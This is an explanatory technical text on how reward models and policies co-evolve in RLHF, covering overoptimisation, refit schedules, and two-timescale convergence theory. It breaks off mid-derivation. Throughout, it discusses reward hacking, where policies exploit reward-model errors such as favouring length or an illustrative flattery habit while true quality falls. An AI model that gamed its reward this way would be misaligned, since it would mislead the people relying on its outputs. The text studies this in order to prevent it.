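# Two-timescale learning dynamics of reward models and policies

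## How reward models and policies are trained together

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. It suits tasks where nobody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad ones. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF was used early on for control problems and became famous with the release of ChatGPT.

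Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains two models. The policy, usually a language model, produces answers, and the reward model gives each answer a numerical score that is used to train the policy. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and generalises to answers that nobody has compared. Each model's training depends on what the other currently does, so whoever runs the training has to decide how fast to update each one.

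For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the final answer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a general move towards such verifiable rewards. Reward models still matter where no check exists, as in clinical counselling and creative writing, the two domains the paper covers.

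### From comparisons to a policy

Training usually starts from a language model that has learned to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. This model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons are collected because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

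The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these choices to scores. It assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns a score gap into a probability: a gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. To fit a reward model $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$, the developer minimises the Bradley-Terry loss over a dataset $D$ of comparisons:

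$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Each training step widens the gap between the reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. The weight on each pair is one minus the probability that the model already gives to the annotator's choice. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 3 therefore has a weight of 0.05, and a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same gap has a weight of 0.95.

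Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero. A jump in average reward after the reward model changes may therefore be meaningless. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) address this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy's average score is zero.

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, then trains to maximise

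$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference policy (typically the model from which training started), and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference policy's:

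$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows fastest when the policy favours answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

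If the reward model stood still, this objective would have an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the policy's best response: the point at which one learner would settle if the other were held still. It shows how strongly $\beta$ governs the outcome. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores one point higher than another gains a factor of about 7 in relative probability; with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. In practice an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each policy update, takes many small steps towards the best response and may stop well short of it.

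### Why the loop is circular

The three steps look like a pipeline, but the optimised policy no longer writes the kind of answer that the annotators compared. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the repeated version as an algorithm. In round $k$, the policy from round $k-1$ writes new pairs of answers, the labeller compares them, a reward model trains on the comparisons, and the policy trains on that reward model. In its simplest form, which uses only the newest comparisons:

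$$\phi_k = \arg\min_\phi L\big(\phi;\, D(\pi_{k-1})\big), \qquad \theta_k = \arg\max_\theta J\big(\theta;\, r_{\phi_k}\big)$$

The policy determines the data in the first equation, and the reward model determines the target in the second, so both learning problems are nonstationary.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with answer length. Suppose that the longer answer was always the better one in the original comparisons. A reward model may infer that longer is better without limit. The policy then lengthens its answers until they reach lengths that no annotator has seen, where extra words no longer help. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) attributes the exploitation of reward models more generally to policies that drift off the data on which those models trained. New comparisons between very long answers would correct the error, but they would also change the reward that the policy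 is trained to maximize. The policy would then move again, perhaps to another region where comparisons are scarce.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside data can settle on shared shortcuts, and it treats human preference data as an ongoing need. Below, "refit" therefore means any update of the reward model on new labels, from a small step to a full retraining.

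### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns higher scores even on new prompts, but those scores no longer reflect what people want.

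Detecting this requires a measurement of true quality throughout training, and human labels are too expensive to collect at every checkpoint. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human labeller with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores count as the truth by definition. The method works as follows:

1. The policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold reward model labels the answer to which it gives the higher score as preferred.
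2. A smaller reward model, the proxy, trains on those labels. It never sees the gold scores themselves.
3. The policy trains on the proxy's scores alone.
4. The experimenter scores the policy's answers with both models at each stage and plots the two curves against KL divergence from the starting policy.

Overoptimisation begins when the gold score starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising. In the original set-up, the gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. This difference in size imitates how human preferences are more complex than the model that approximates them.

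Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out one source of error, since real annotators' labels can differ from what those annotators intend. They also note that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people. Their labels also contain no noise, because the gold reward model always prefers the higher-scoring answer, however small the margin. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) instead draws each simulated choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so close pairs get inconsistent labels, as they would from people. Noiseless labels are likely to make very frequent refits look safer than they are.

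### Three schedules

Asghari and colleagues define the main schedules side by side. They have 200,000 training prompts and collect one label per prompt, in batches of 64. The table gives the resulting number of refits.

| Schedule | Whose answers the labeller compares | When the reward model changes | Refits over 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting policy's | Once, after all the labels are in | 1 |
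| Periodic RLHF | Those of the policy from the latest round | Every 400 batches (25,600 labels) | About 8 |
| Online RLHF | The current policy's | Every batch (64 labels) | 3,125 |

Asghari and colleagues' periodic version retrains both models from their starting parameters in each round, using all the labels collected so far. Shorter periods require many more complete training runs, which soon take too much compute to be practical. The online version avoids this by updating the existing models slightly after each batch of 64 labels, with one reward-model step and then two policy steps before it requests the next batch. They report that the online version uses labels much more efficiently than the offline schedule.

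### Three clocks

The refit interval is the number of policy updates between consecutive refits of the reward model. Saying that the policy learns "ten times faster" than the reward model is still ambiguous unless the writer specifies how time is measured.

Gradient steps are the easiest measure to count and the least informative. Their number ignores the learning rate, so ten small policy steps may move the policy less than one large one. The number of steps can also change while an interval stays fixed by another measure. In the periodic schedule just described, the interval stays at 25,600 labels, but the policy trains on a larger dataset in every round, so each interval contains more policy updates than the last.

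The number of labels measures how much new evidence each refit contains, and labels are usually what costs money. KL divergence between refits measures how far the policy has moved. It tracks the danger most closely, because a reward model becomes unreliable when the policy's answers stop resembling its training data. Gao and colleagues observe that, without a KL penalty, divergence from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If it reaches 1 nat after 100 steps, it reaches about 4 after 200 and 9 after 300, so equal blocks of steps add 1, 3 and then 5 nats. For this reason, they use the square root of KL divergence as a measure of distance, which makes the three blocks equal. A limit set in nats also needs a stated reference point, either the starting policy or the policy at the last refit.

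Different optimisation methods accumulate KL divergence at very different rates, so a limit tuned for one may not suit another. A small, targeted change to a policy can also alter its behaviour a great deal while barely affecting the divergence.

A theoretical result connects the labels to the divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as draws from a normal distribution of true quality with standard deviation $\sigma_R$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

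$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever quantity is smaller sets the ceiling. The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels: ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 extra nats. Optimising further brings no guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation. The proof assumes, however, that the choice of pairs carries no information about their quality. That fits offline RLHF. It does not fit a loop in which an already improved policy writes the next pairs, so the formula offers a rough guide to a single refit interval and no proven rule for a sequence of them.

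### Lag and noise

A schedule can fail because the reward model lags behind the policy. The policy then spends most of its updates optimizing against a reward model trained on data from an earlier policy, and errors that a few fresh comparisons would have exposed have time to grow. Offline RLHF is the extreme case, since the reward model is never updated to correct them.

Refitting very often carries the opposite risk, that the reward model fits noise because it has too few labels. If annotators prefer the more detailed answer 52% of the time, the less detailed answer will still win a majority by chance in about one in three batches of 64 comparisons. Across 25,600 comparisons, this practically never happens. An online reward model can reduce the noise by taking small steps, which average over many recent batches. But smaller steps also make it slower to adapt when the policy changes, which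 brings back some of the lag.

Frequent corrections are meant to keep the reward model close to the objective it stands for. Whether they do depends on correcting it before the policy has changed much, and on using enough labels to move the reward model in the right direction.

### Fixed points and the eigenvalue test

The reward model and policy have settled when they reach a fixed point, which is a state that an update leaves unchanged. If training maps a state $z$ to $f(z)$, then $z^*$ is a fixed point when $f(z^*) = z^*$. In the RLHF loop, a fixed point is a reward model and a policy that are each already the best response to the other. Training may not reach such a pair even if one exists.

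One variable is enough to see why. Let $z$ be the average length of a policy's answers, in hundreds of words, and let the reward be highest at 3. With reward $-\tfrac12(z-3)^2$ and step size $\eta$, gradient ascent gives

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta\,(3 - z_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad z_{t+1} - 3 = (1-\eta)(z_t - 3)$$

The fixed point is 3 at every step size. Each update multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta$, and that factor decides what happens. Starting from a length of 1:

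- With $\eta = 0.5$ the factor is 0.5, and the length goes 2, 2.5, 2.75, approaching 3 from below.
- With $\eta = 1.5$ the factor is −0.5, and the length goes 4, 2.5, 3.25. It overshoots each time but still settles.
- With $\eta = 2.1$ the factor is −1.1, and the length goes 5.2, 0.58, 5.66. The swings grow.

The fixed point is stable when the factor lies strictly between −1 and 1. If the update rule is nonlinear, the derivative $f'(z^*)$ replaces the factor, and the test holds only near the fixed point.

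With two learners, the single factor becomes a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Its diagonal entries describe how each learner's error carries over to its own next step, and the other entries describe how it affects the other learner. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the factors by which it stretches errors along particular directions, and the fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue has absolute value below 1. If the eigenvalues are complex, a disturbance in the reward model passes to the policy and back again, and the pair oscillates as it settles or diverges. Theorists often treat training as a continuous flow instead, the limit of very small steps. The fixed point is then stable if every eigenvalue of the flow's Jacobian has a negative real part.

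An eigenvalue of exactly 1 produces drift, because errors along its eigenvector neither shrink nor grow, so random disturbances accumulate. The arbitrary constant in the Bradley-Terry scores drifts this way because nothing in the loss restores it after a disturbance. This drift is harmless because the policy's objective does not depend on the constant.

The labeller compares only answers that the policy writes, so the reward model and policy can be stable even while the reward model remains wrong about better answers that the policy never produces.

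## When two coupled learners converge at different speeds

The eigenvalue test applies to small errors near a known fixed point, without noise. A training run starts far from any fixed point, and every batch of labels pushes it in a slightly wrong direction. Stochastic approximation deals with this situation. It studies procedures that solve an equation by taking many small steps based on noisy measurements. In 1997, Vivek Borkar extended it to two coupled procedures with different step sizes. His theorem is the main theoretical reason to expect a reward model and a policy to converge together when one learns much faster than the other.

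### Borkar's theorem

Let $x$ stand for the fast learner's parameters and $y$ for the slow learner's. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, restates the theorem for two updates of this form:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\,[h(x_n,y_n) + M_{n+1}], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + \gamma_n\,[g(x_n,y_n) + M'_{n+1}]$$

The functions $h$ and $g$, called drifts, give the average direction of each update, and $M$ and $M'$ are noise. If the reward model is the fast learner, $h(x,y)$ is the average downhill direction of the Bradley-Terry loss on answers from the policy $y$, and $M_{n+1}$ is the difference between the direction computed from one batch of labels and that average.

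The theorem has six assumptions:

1. Both drifts are Lipschitz: moving the parameters by some distance changes the drift by at most a fixed multiple of that distance.
2. The noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its variance grows no faster than $1+\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2$.
3. The step sizes satisfy
$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \sum_n \gamma_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n (\alpha_n^2 + \gamma_n^2) < \infty, \qquad \frac{\gamma_n}{\alpha_n} \to 0$$
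4. The parameters stay bounded throughout the run, with probability one.
5. If $y$ is held still, the equation $\dot x = h(x,y)$ leads from every starting point to a single stable equilibrium $\lambda(y)$, and $\lambda$ is Lipschitz too. This is the fast learner's best response.
6. The reduced equation $\dot y = g(\lambda(y),y)$, in which the fast learner always sits at its best response, leads from every starting point to a single stable equilibrium $y^*$.

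Under these assumptions $y_n$ converges to $y^*$ and $x_n$ to $\lambda(y^*)$, with probability one.

The infinite sums of step sizes let a learner travel any distance it needs to. If the steps added up to 5, a learner with a drift of size 1 could never cover a distance of 10. The finite sums of squares limit the accumulated noise, because each step adds variance in proportion to the square of its size. The vanishing ratio of step sizes makes one learner slow relative to the other.

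The pair $\alpha_n = n^{-0.6}$ and $\gamma_n = n^{-1}$ meets all three conditions. Their squares sum to about 5.6 and 1.6, and the ratio of the slow step to the fast one, $n^{-0.4}$, falls to 0.16 after 100 updates, 0.025 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million. Steps of $10/n$ and $1/n$ fail because the ratio stays at one tenth. Constant steps also fail because their squares sum to infinity.

### Why the proof works

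We can measure each learner's progress by the sum of its step sizes so far. With the step sizes above, between update 1,000 and update 1,000,000 this sum grows by about 588 for the fast learner and about 6.9 for the slow learner.

Eventually, the slow learner barely moves over any fixed stretch of the fast learner's progress. The fast learner then behaves as if $y$ were constant and, by assumption 5, converges to $\lambda(y)$. Noise does not prevent this, because the sum of the squares of the remaining steps shrinks as training goes on. By the time the slow learner has moved noticeably, the fast learner has had time to settle many times over, so $\lambda(y)$ can replace $x$ in the slow learner's drift with an error that vanishes. This gives the reduced equation, which leads to $y^*$. Borkar compares the fast learner to a subroutine of the slow one that runs alongside it, so the slow learner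 doesn't have to wait for it to finish.

*Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues, 2017) makes the argument more concrete by tracking the gap $z_n = x_n - \lambda(y_n)$ instead of $x_n$. Each update shrinks the gap by a fraction proportional to $\alpha_n$, but also widens it by a distance proportional to $\gamma_n$, because the slow learner's movement shifts the best response. The two effects balance when the gap is of order $\gamma_n/\alpha_n$, so the gap can vanish only if this ratio does.

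A difference in speed can stabilise a pair of learners that would otherwise diverge. Let $y$ be how much a policy pads its answers, and let $x$ be the penalty for padding that the reward model has learned so far. New labels move the penalty towards the level of padding, so $\dot x = y - x$. The policy follows $\dot y = 2y - 3x$, where an old error in the reward model encourages more padding and the learned penalty discourages it. For a fixed $y$, the reward model's best response is $\lambda(y) = y$. Substituting this for $x$ in the policy's equation gives $\dot y = -y$, which is stable. At equal speeds, the eigenvalues of the full system are $0.5 \pm 0.87i$, and the padding oscillates with growing amplitude. If the reward model learns ten times faster, the eigenvalues become −1.55 and −6.45, and the pair settles without oscillating. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic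 Approximation*, names actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, as a practical case of the same kind.

A ratio of ten is enough in this example. The ratio a system needs depends on constants that Borkar's theorem does not specify, so the theorem requires the ratio to grow without bound. The next section covers finite thresholds.

### Boundedness and correlated data

Assumption 4 is awkward because it rules out divergence, which is exactly what a developer worries about. *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Borkar and Meyn, 2000) removed the assumption for a single learner by examining the drift very far from the origin. If the equation governing the drift there leads back towards the origin, the parameters stay bounded.

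For two learners, Vidyasagar derives boundedness from an energy-like quantity, a weighted sum of one term for the slow learner's distance from the fixed point and another for the fast learner's distance from its best response. Once the ratio of slow to fast step sizes is small enough, the expected value of this quantity falls at every update, apart from noise terms whose total is finite. A classical theorem on random sequences then gives boundedness and convergence. This requires a stronger stability assumption than Borkar's, that each learner approaches its equilibrium exponentially fast from any starting point when the other is held still or has settled.

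Vidyasagar's version also allows measurements with a systematic error, if the error shrinks as training proceeds. Preference labels often break this condition. Annotators who favour longer answers at the start of a run will probably still favour them at the end. The reward model and policy may still converge, but to the fixed point of the biased labels.

Correlated data are a separate difficulty. In a robotics task or a game, each observation depends on the one before, so the noise no longer averages to zero given the past. Mahadevan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove boundedness and convergence when the noise comes from a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. Their proof lets each learner affect the other and does not force the parameters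 back into a fixed region. Its main step is the inequality

$$\|x_n\| \le K\big(1 + \max_{i\le n}\|y_i\|\big)$$

where $K$ is a constant for the run in question. Most earlier proofs tried to bound the fast learner by the slow learner's current size. Bounding it by the slow learner's largest size so far is easier to establish and turns out to be enough.

Mahadevan and colleagues also dispute a competing proof by Chandak and colleagues, which infers from a bounded mean square that individual runs stay bounded. Their counterexample is a quantity that, independently at each update $n$, equals $\sqrt n$ with probability $1/n$ and zero otherwise. Its mean square is always 1, but in almost every run it reaches arbitrarily large values. A developer who can afford only one large training run needs the guarantee to hold for individual runs.

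Whether RLHF needs these extensions depends on where the answers come from. If each update uses a fresh batch from the current policy, the noise averages to zero because $h$ is an average over that policy's answers. Reusing stored answers from earlier policies introduces correlation and makes the data depend on the learners. Borkar's 2024 paper and Karmakar and Bhatnagar's *Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Controlled Markov noise* (2015) both cover noise that depends on the learners, but Borkar assumes boundedness. Mahadevan and colleagues prove boundedness, but for a chain whose stationary distribution does not depend on the learners. Neither Borkar's result nor theirs shows that an RLHF loop with a buffer of old answers stays bounded.

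### How fast the pair converges

Borkar's theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence. Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, studied linear drifts with independent noise and showed that the suitably rescaled error approaches a normal distribution. In the linear case, the slow learner can reach a mean squared error of order $1/n$, even though the fast learner's is only of the order of its step size, $\alpha_n$. The fast learner's noise affects the slow learner, but positive and negative errors cancel over time.

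With nonlinear drifts they may not cancel. Consider a policy that trains on whichever of two answers the reward model scores higher. Noise in the scores raises the winning score on average, so errors of either sign push in the same direction. Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, measure this effect with a smoothness index $q$. It is 0 when the slow learner's drift may have a kink in the fast learner's error and 1 when the drift is smooth to second order. For fast steps $n^{-a}$, with $a$ between ½ and 1, and slow steps proportional to $1/n$, they prove that the slow learner's error $Y_n$ satisfies

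$$\mathbb{E}\|Y_n\|^2 \le C\big(n^{-1} + n^{-a(1+q)}\big)$$

With $a = 0.6$, the second term stops mattering once $q$ reaches two thirds. Sarkar and Aggarwal also construct a case that converges no faster than the bound, so no proof could improve it for all systems. They recover the $1/n$ rate by changing the algorithm. They add a third variable, updated at an intermediate speed, that estimates the average error, and subtract this estimate from the slow update. So far this works in a simplified model where the algorithm can observe the error term directly, which is not possible with a real reward model.

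Dalal and colleagues obtained the first bound that holds after a finite number of updates. It covers linear drifts and an algorithm that pulls the parameters back into a fixed region at updates 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. For fast steps $n^{-a}$ and slow steps $n^{-c}$, with $0<a<c<1$, both $\|y_n - y^*\|$ and the gap $\|z_n\|$ are at most

$$C\max\Big\{n^{-a/2}\sqrt{\ln(n/\delta)},\ n^{-(c-a)}\Big\}$$

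with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term reflects noise and shrinks faster when the fast steps are smaller. The second reflects the moving best response and shrinks faster when the two speeds are further apart. With $c$ close to 1, an exponent of $a = 0.9$ leaves a lag term of only $n^{-0.1}$, while $a = 0.6$ leaves a noise term of about $n^{-0.3}$. The best compromise is $a = 2/3$, where both shrink roughly like $n^{-1/3}$.

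The table applies the four results to the step sizes $n^{-0.6}$ and $n^{-1}$. For the result from Dalal and colleagues, the slow exponent is just below 1 instead. The last column omits constants and logarithms, so it can be used to compare rates but not to predict the error of an actual run.

| Result | Drifts | Squared error falls like | At a million updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konda and Tsitsiklis | Linear | $n^{-1}$, slow learner | 0.000001 |
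| Dalal and colleagues | Linear, with projection | $n^{-0.6}$, both learners | 0.00025 |
| Sarkar and Aggarwal | Nonlinear, smooth | $n^{-1}$, slow learner | 0.000001 |
| Sarkar and Aggarwal | Nonlinear, with a kink | $n^{-0.6}$, slow learner | 0.00025 |
| Vidyasagar | Nonlinear | Almost $n^{-0.2}$, both learners | 0.06 |

Vidyasagar's method does much better with other step sizes, and the squared error can fall almost as fast as $1/n$. This requires the fast learner's step size to shrink nearly as quickly as the slow learner's, for instance as $n^{-0.95}$ against $n^{-1}$. If the two started with equal step sizes, the slow learner's would still be half the fast learner's after a million updates. Vidyasagar finds this somewhat counter-intuitive. An asymptotic guarantee can therefore hold even if the step sizes barely separate during any run a developer could afford.

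Constants can matter just as much. Sarkar and Aggarwal require the product of the slow learner's pull towards its fixed point and the constant in its step size to exceed one half. With steps of exactly $1/n$ and a pull of 0.1, the initial error shrinks only like $n^{-0.1}$, so about a quarter of it remains after a million updates.

### Constant step sizes: lag against noise

Developers generally use learning rates that stay constant for long stretches or fall to zero on a fixed schedule. Neither choice meets Borkar's step-size conditions. With constant steps, the learners end up moving around within a neighbourhood of the fixed point, and it is useful to know how large that neighbourhood is.

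A one-variable model gives the answer for a reward model that tracks a moving policy. Let $m_t$ be the score that the reward model ought to give at update $t$. The policy's learning shifts this target by $v$ per update. The reward model holds an estimate $w_t$, receives a noisy measurement $m_t + \xi_t$ from the labels, and moves a fraction $b$ of the way towards it:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + b\,(m_t + \xi_t - w_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + v$$

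The noise $\xi_t$ is independent across updates, with mean zero and variance $s^2$. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error $e_t = m_t - w_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-b)\,e_t + v - b\,\xi_t$$

For $b$ between 0 and 2 the error settles into a steady pattern. Its mean $\bar e$ must satisfy $\bar e = (1-b)\bar e + v$, so

$$\bar e = \frac{v}{b}$$

This is the lag. The variance $V$ must satisfy $V = (1-b)^2V + b^2s^2$, so

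$$V = \frac{b^2s^2}{1-(1-b)^2} = \frac{b\,s^2}{2-b}$$

The expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance:

$$E(b) = \frac{v^2}{b^2} + \frac{b\,s^2}{2-b}$$

A larger $b$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The next table sets $s^2 = 1$ and $v = 0.01$.

| Step $b$ | Lag $v/b$ | Squared lag | Noise variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
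| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.334 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The sum is smallest near $b = 0.07$, so even the learner that is supposed to be fast can update too quickly. A reward model that jumps all the way to each new measurement does about as badly as one that is seven times too slow.

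Setting the derivative of $E$ to zero gives $b^3 = v^2(2-b)^2/s^2$. When $b$ is small, this is close to

$$b^* \approx \left(\frac{2v}{s}\right)^{2/3}$$

If the policy's speed doubles, the reward model's optimal step size becomes about 1.6 times as large. At the optimal step size, lag accounts for about one third of the squared error and noise for two thirds. If a developer can estimate both, a lag share well above one third suggests that the reward model is too slow, and a share well below one third suggests that it is too fast.

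Two other changes lower the error. Making the policy ten times slower ($v = 0.001$) reduces the reward model's best step to about 0.016 and the smallest squared error from 0.057 to about 0.012, but the policy then needs ten times as many updates to cover the same distance. At the original policy speed, averaging 64 independent labels in each update cuts the noise variance to 1/64. The reward model can then learn faster, with a best step of about 0.27, and the squared error falls to about 0.004.

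This result assumes that the target moves steadily in one direction. If it instead takes random steps of the same typical size, 0.01, with independent signs, successive shifts partly cancel, the best $b$ drops to about 0.01, and the minimum squared error is about 0.01. Steady drift probably describes overoptimisation better, because a policy that has found a flaw in its reward model keeps moving towards that flaw. Near a fixed point, the drift fades and mostly noise remains, so a smaller $b$ works better. Decreasing step sizes make this adjustment automatically.

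### What carries over to RLHF

Adam, a common optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Multiplying a loss by ten therefore makes a plain gradient step ten times as long but leaves Adam's step about the same. The ratio of two learning rates is a poor guide to the ratio of the learners' speeds, so a developer has to measure movement directly, for example as the change per update in the reward model's scores on a fixed set of answers and the policy's KL divergence per update. When the reward model is near its best response, its gradients are mostly noise, which Adam can amplify, keeping the model moving.

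None of the theorems above covers Adam as developers usually run it. Treating the policy as frozen and the reward model as settled still makes sense if the reward model settles under Adam when the policy is held fixed. A developer can check this by freezing the policy, continuing to train the reward model on fresh labels, and watching whether its scores stop shifting in any consistent direction.

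Batch refits depart further from Borkar's setting. Under the periodic schedule, each model may go most of the way to its best response in every round, so neither is slow. The eigenvalue test still applies if each round is treated as one update. If the policy moves only a little per round, the reward model again counts as the fast learner, but its lag grows between refits. If the policy moves 0.01 per update, 100 updates after a perfect refit leave the reward model with an error of 1, as large as the lag of a continuously trained reward model with $b = 0.01$.

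The assumption of a single best response can fail harmlessly, as with the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores or the many neural network parameter settings that produce identical scores. The failure is serious when several reward models score the policy's current answers alike but score other answers differently. The policy's next update can then depend on which of these models training happened to produce.

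Borkar's 2024 extension allows for several equilibria, but its conclusion is weaker. At each $y$ the slow learner may have a set of possible drifts, and the theorem shows that its long-run path lies in a region consistent with them. This doesn't rule out cycles, or two runs of the same recipe ending in different places. Borkar describes predicting which equilibrium behaviour will occur as an open problem.

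Sometimes no best response exists. If the labels contain no contradictions and the reward model can rank every pair correctly, multiplying all its correctly ranked scores by a constant greater than one always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss. The scores then grow without limit, which also breaks the boundedness assumption. This can happen with the noiseless labels of a gold reward model. Disagreement among human annotators helps prevent it, and so does weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

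Developers also stop policies well before they converge. Mahadevan and colleagues' theorem shows that the gap between the fast learner and its best response vanishes, and that the slow learner reaches its fixed point. Stopping the policy early gives up only the second result. A reward model that has tracked the policy is still roughly right for the current policy, to within the lag and noise calculated above. Cutting the reward model's training short does more damage, because the policy then trains on scores from a reward model that has not yet adjusted to it. With $b = 0.07$, five updates on a fixed target remove only 30% of an initial error, and it takes about 14 to remove nearly two thirds.

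## How much difference in speed is enough

Borkar's theorem requires a growing speed ratio, but any constant ratio above 2 would have been enough in the padding example. Control engineers have calculated such thresholds for decades, for circuits, power generators and other machines in which some parts respond much faster than others. Their methods, called singular perturbation methods, apply to any pair of coupled learners.

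### A slow equation and a fast one

In a singularly perturbed system, a small number $\varepsilon$ multiplies the rate of change of the fast variable:

$$\dot x = f(x,y), \qquad \varepsilon\,\dot y = g(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the slow variable and $y$ the fast one, the reverse of Borkar's notation. Dividing the second equation by $\varepsilon$ gives $\dot y = \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,g(x,y)$, so $r = 1/\varepsilon$ is the speed ratio. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero turns the second equation from a differential equation into the condition $0 = g(x,y)$, which is why the perturbation is called singular. The solution $y = h(x)$ of this condition is the fast learner's best response.

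Engineers replace the full system with the two simpler ones that Borkar's theorem also uses. The reduced system is $\dot x = f(x,h(x))$. The boundary-layer system is $dy/ds = g(x,y)$, with $x$ held fixed and $s = t/\varepsilon$ as the faster timescale. In *Almost Sure Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, Tadić notes that algorithms of Borkar's kind are singularly perturbed systems with noise and discrete steps.

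Tikhonov's theorem justifies the replacement if the functions are smooth and the fast variable converges exponentially to its best response $h(x)$ when $x$ is held fixed. For small $\varepsilon$, the slow variable then stays within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of the reduced system's solution. After a short initial period in which it moves rapidly toward $h(x)$, the fast variable also stays within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$ of $h(x)$.

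The theorem covers only a finite interval of time, as its restatement in *Singular-Perturbations-Based Analysis of Dynamic Consensus in Directed Networks of Heterogeneous Nonlinear Systems* (2022) makes explicit, so small errors could still grow later. Saberi's doctoral thesis, *Stability and Control of Nonlinear Singularly Perturbed Systems* (1983), gives conditions under which the approximation holds indefinitely. Choosing a speed ratio also requires knowing how small $\varepsilon$ has to be.

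### Example A: a policy that runs away on its own

The following pair is an illustration, not evidence about real systems. Let $x$ be the strength of some habit in a policy's answers, such as flattery, measured from its level at the fixed point. Let $y$ be the extra score that the reward model gives to the habit, so a negative $y$ is a penalty. They follow

$$\dot x = x + y, \qquad \dot y = r\,(-x - 0.5\,y)$$

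Without a penalty, the habit reinforces itself. New labels push the reward model towards a penalty of twice the habit's strength, because $-x - 0.5y = 0$ gives $h(x) = -2x$. Substituting this into the policy's equation gives $\dot x = -x$, so the reduced system is stable.

The full system has the Jacobian

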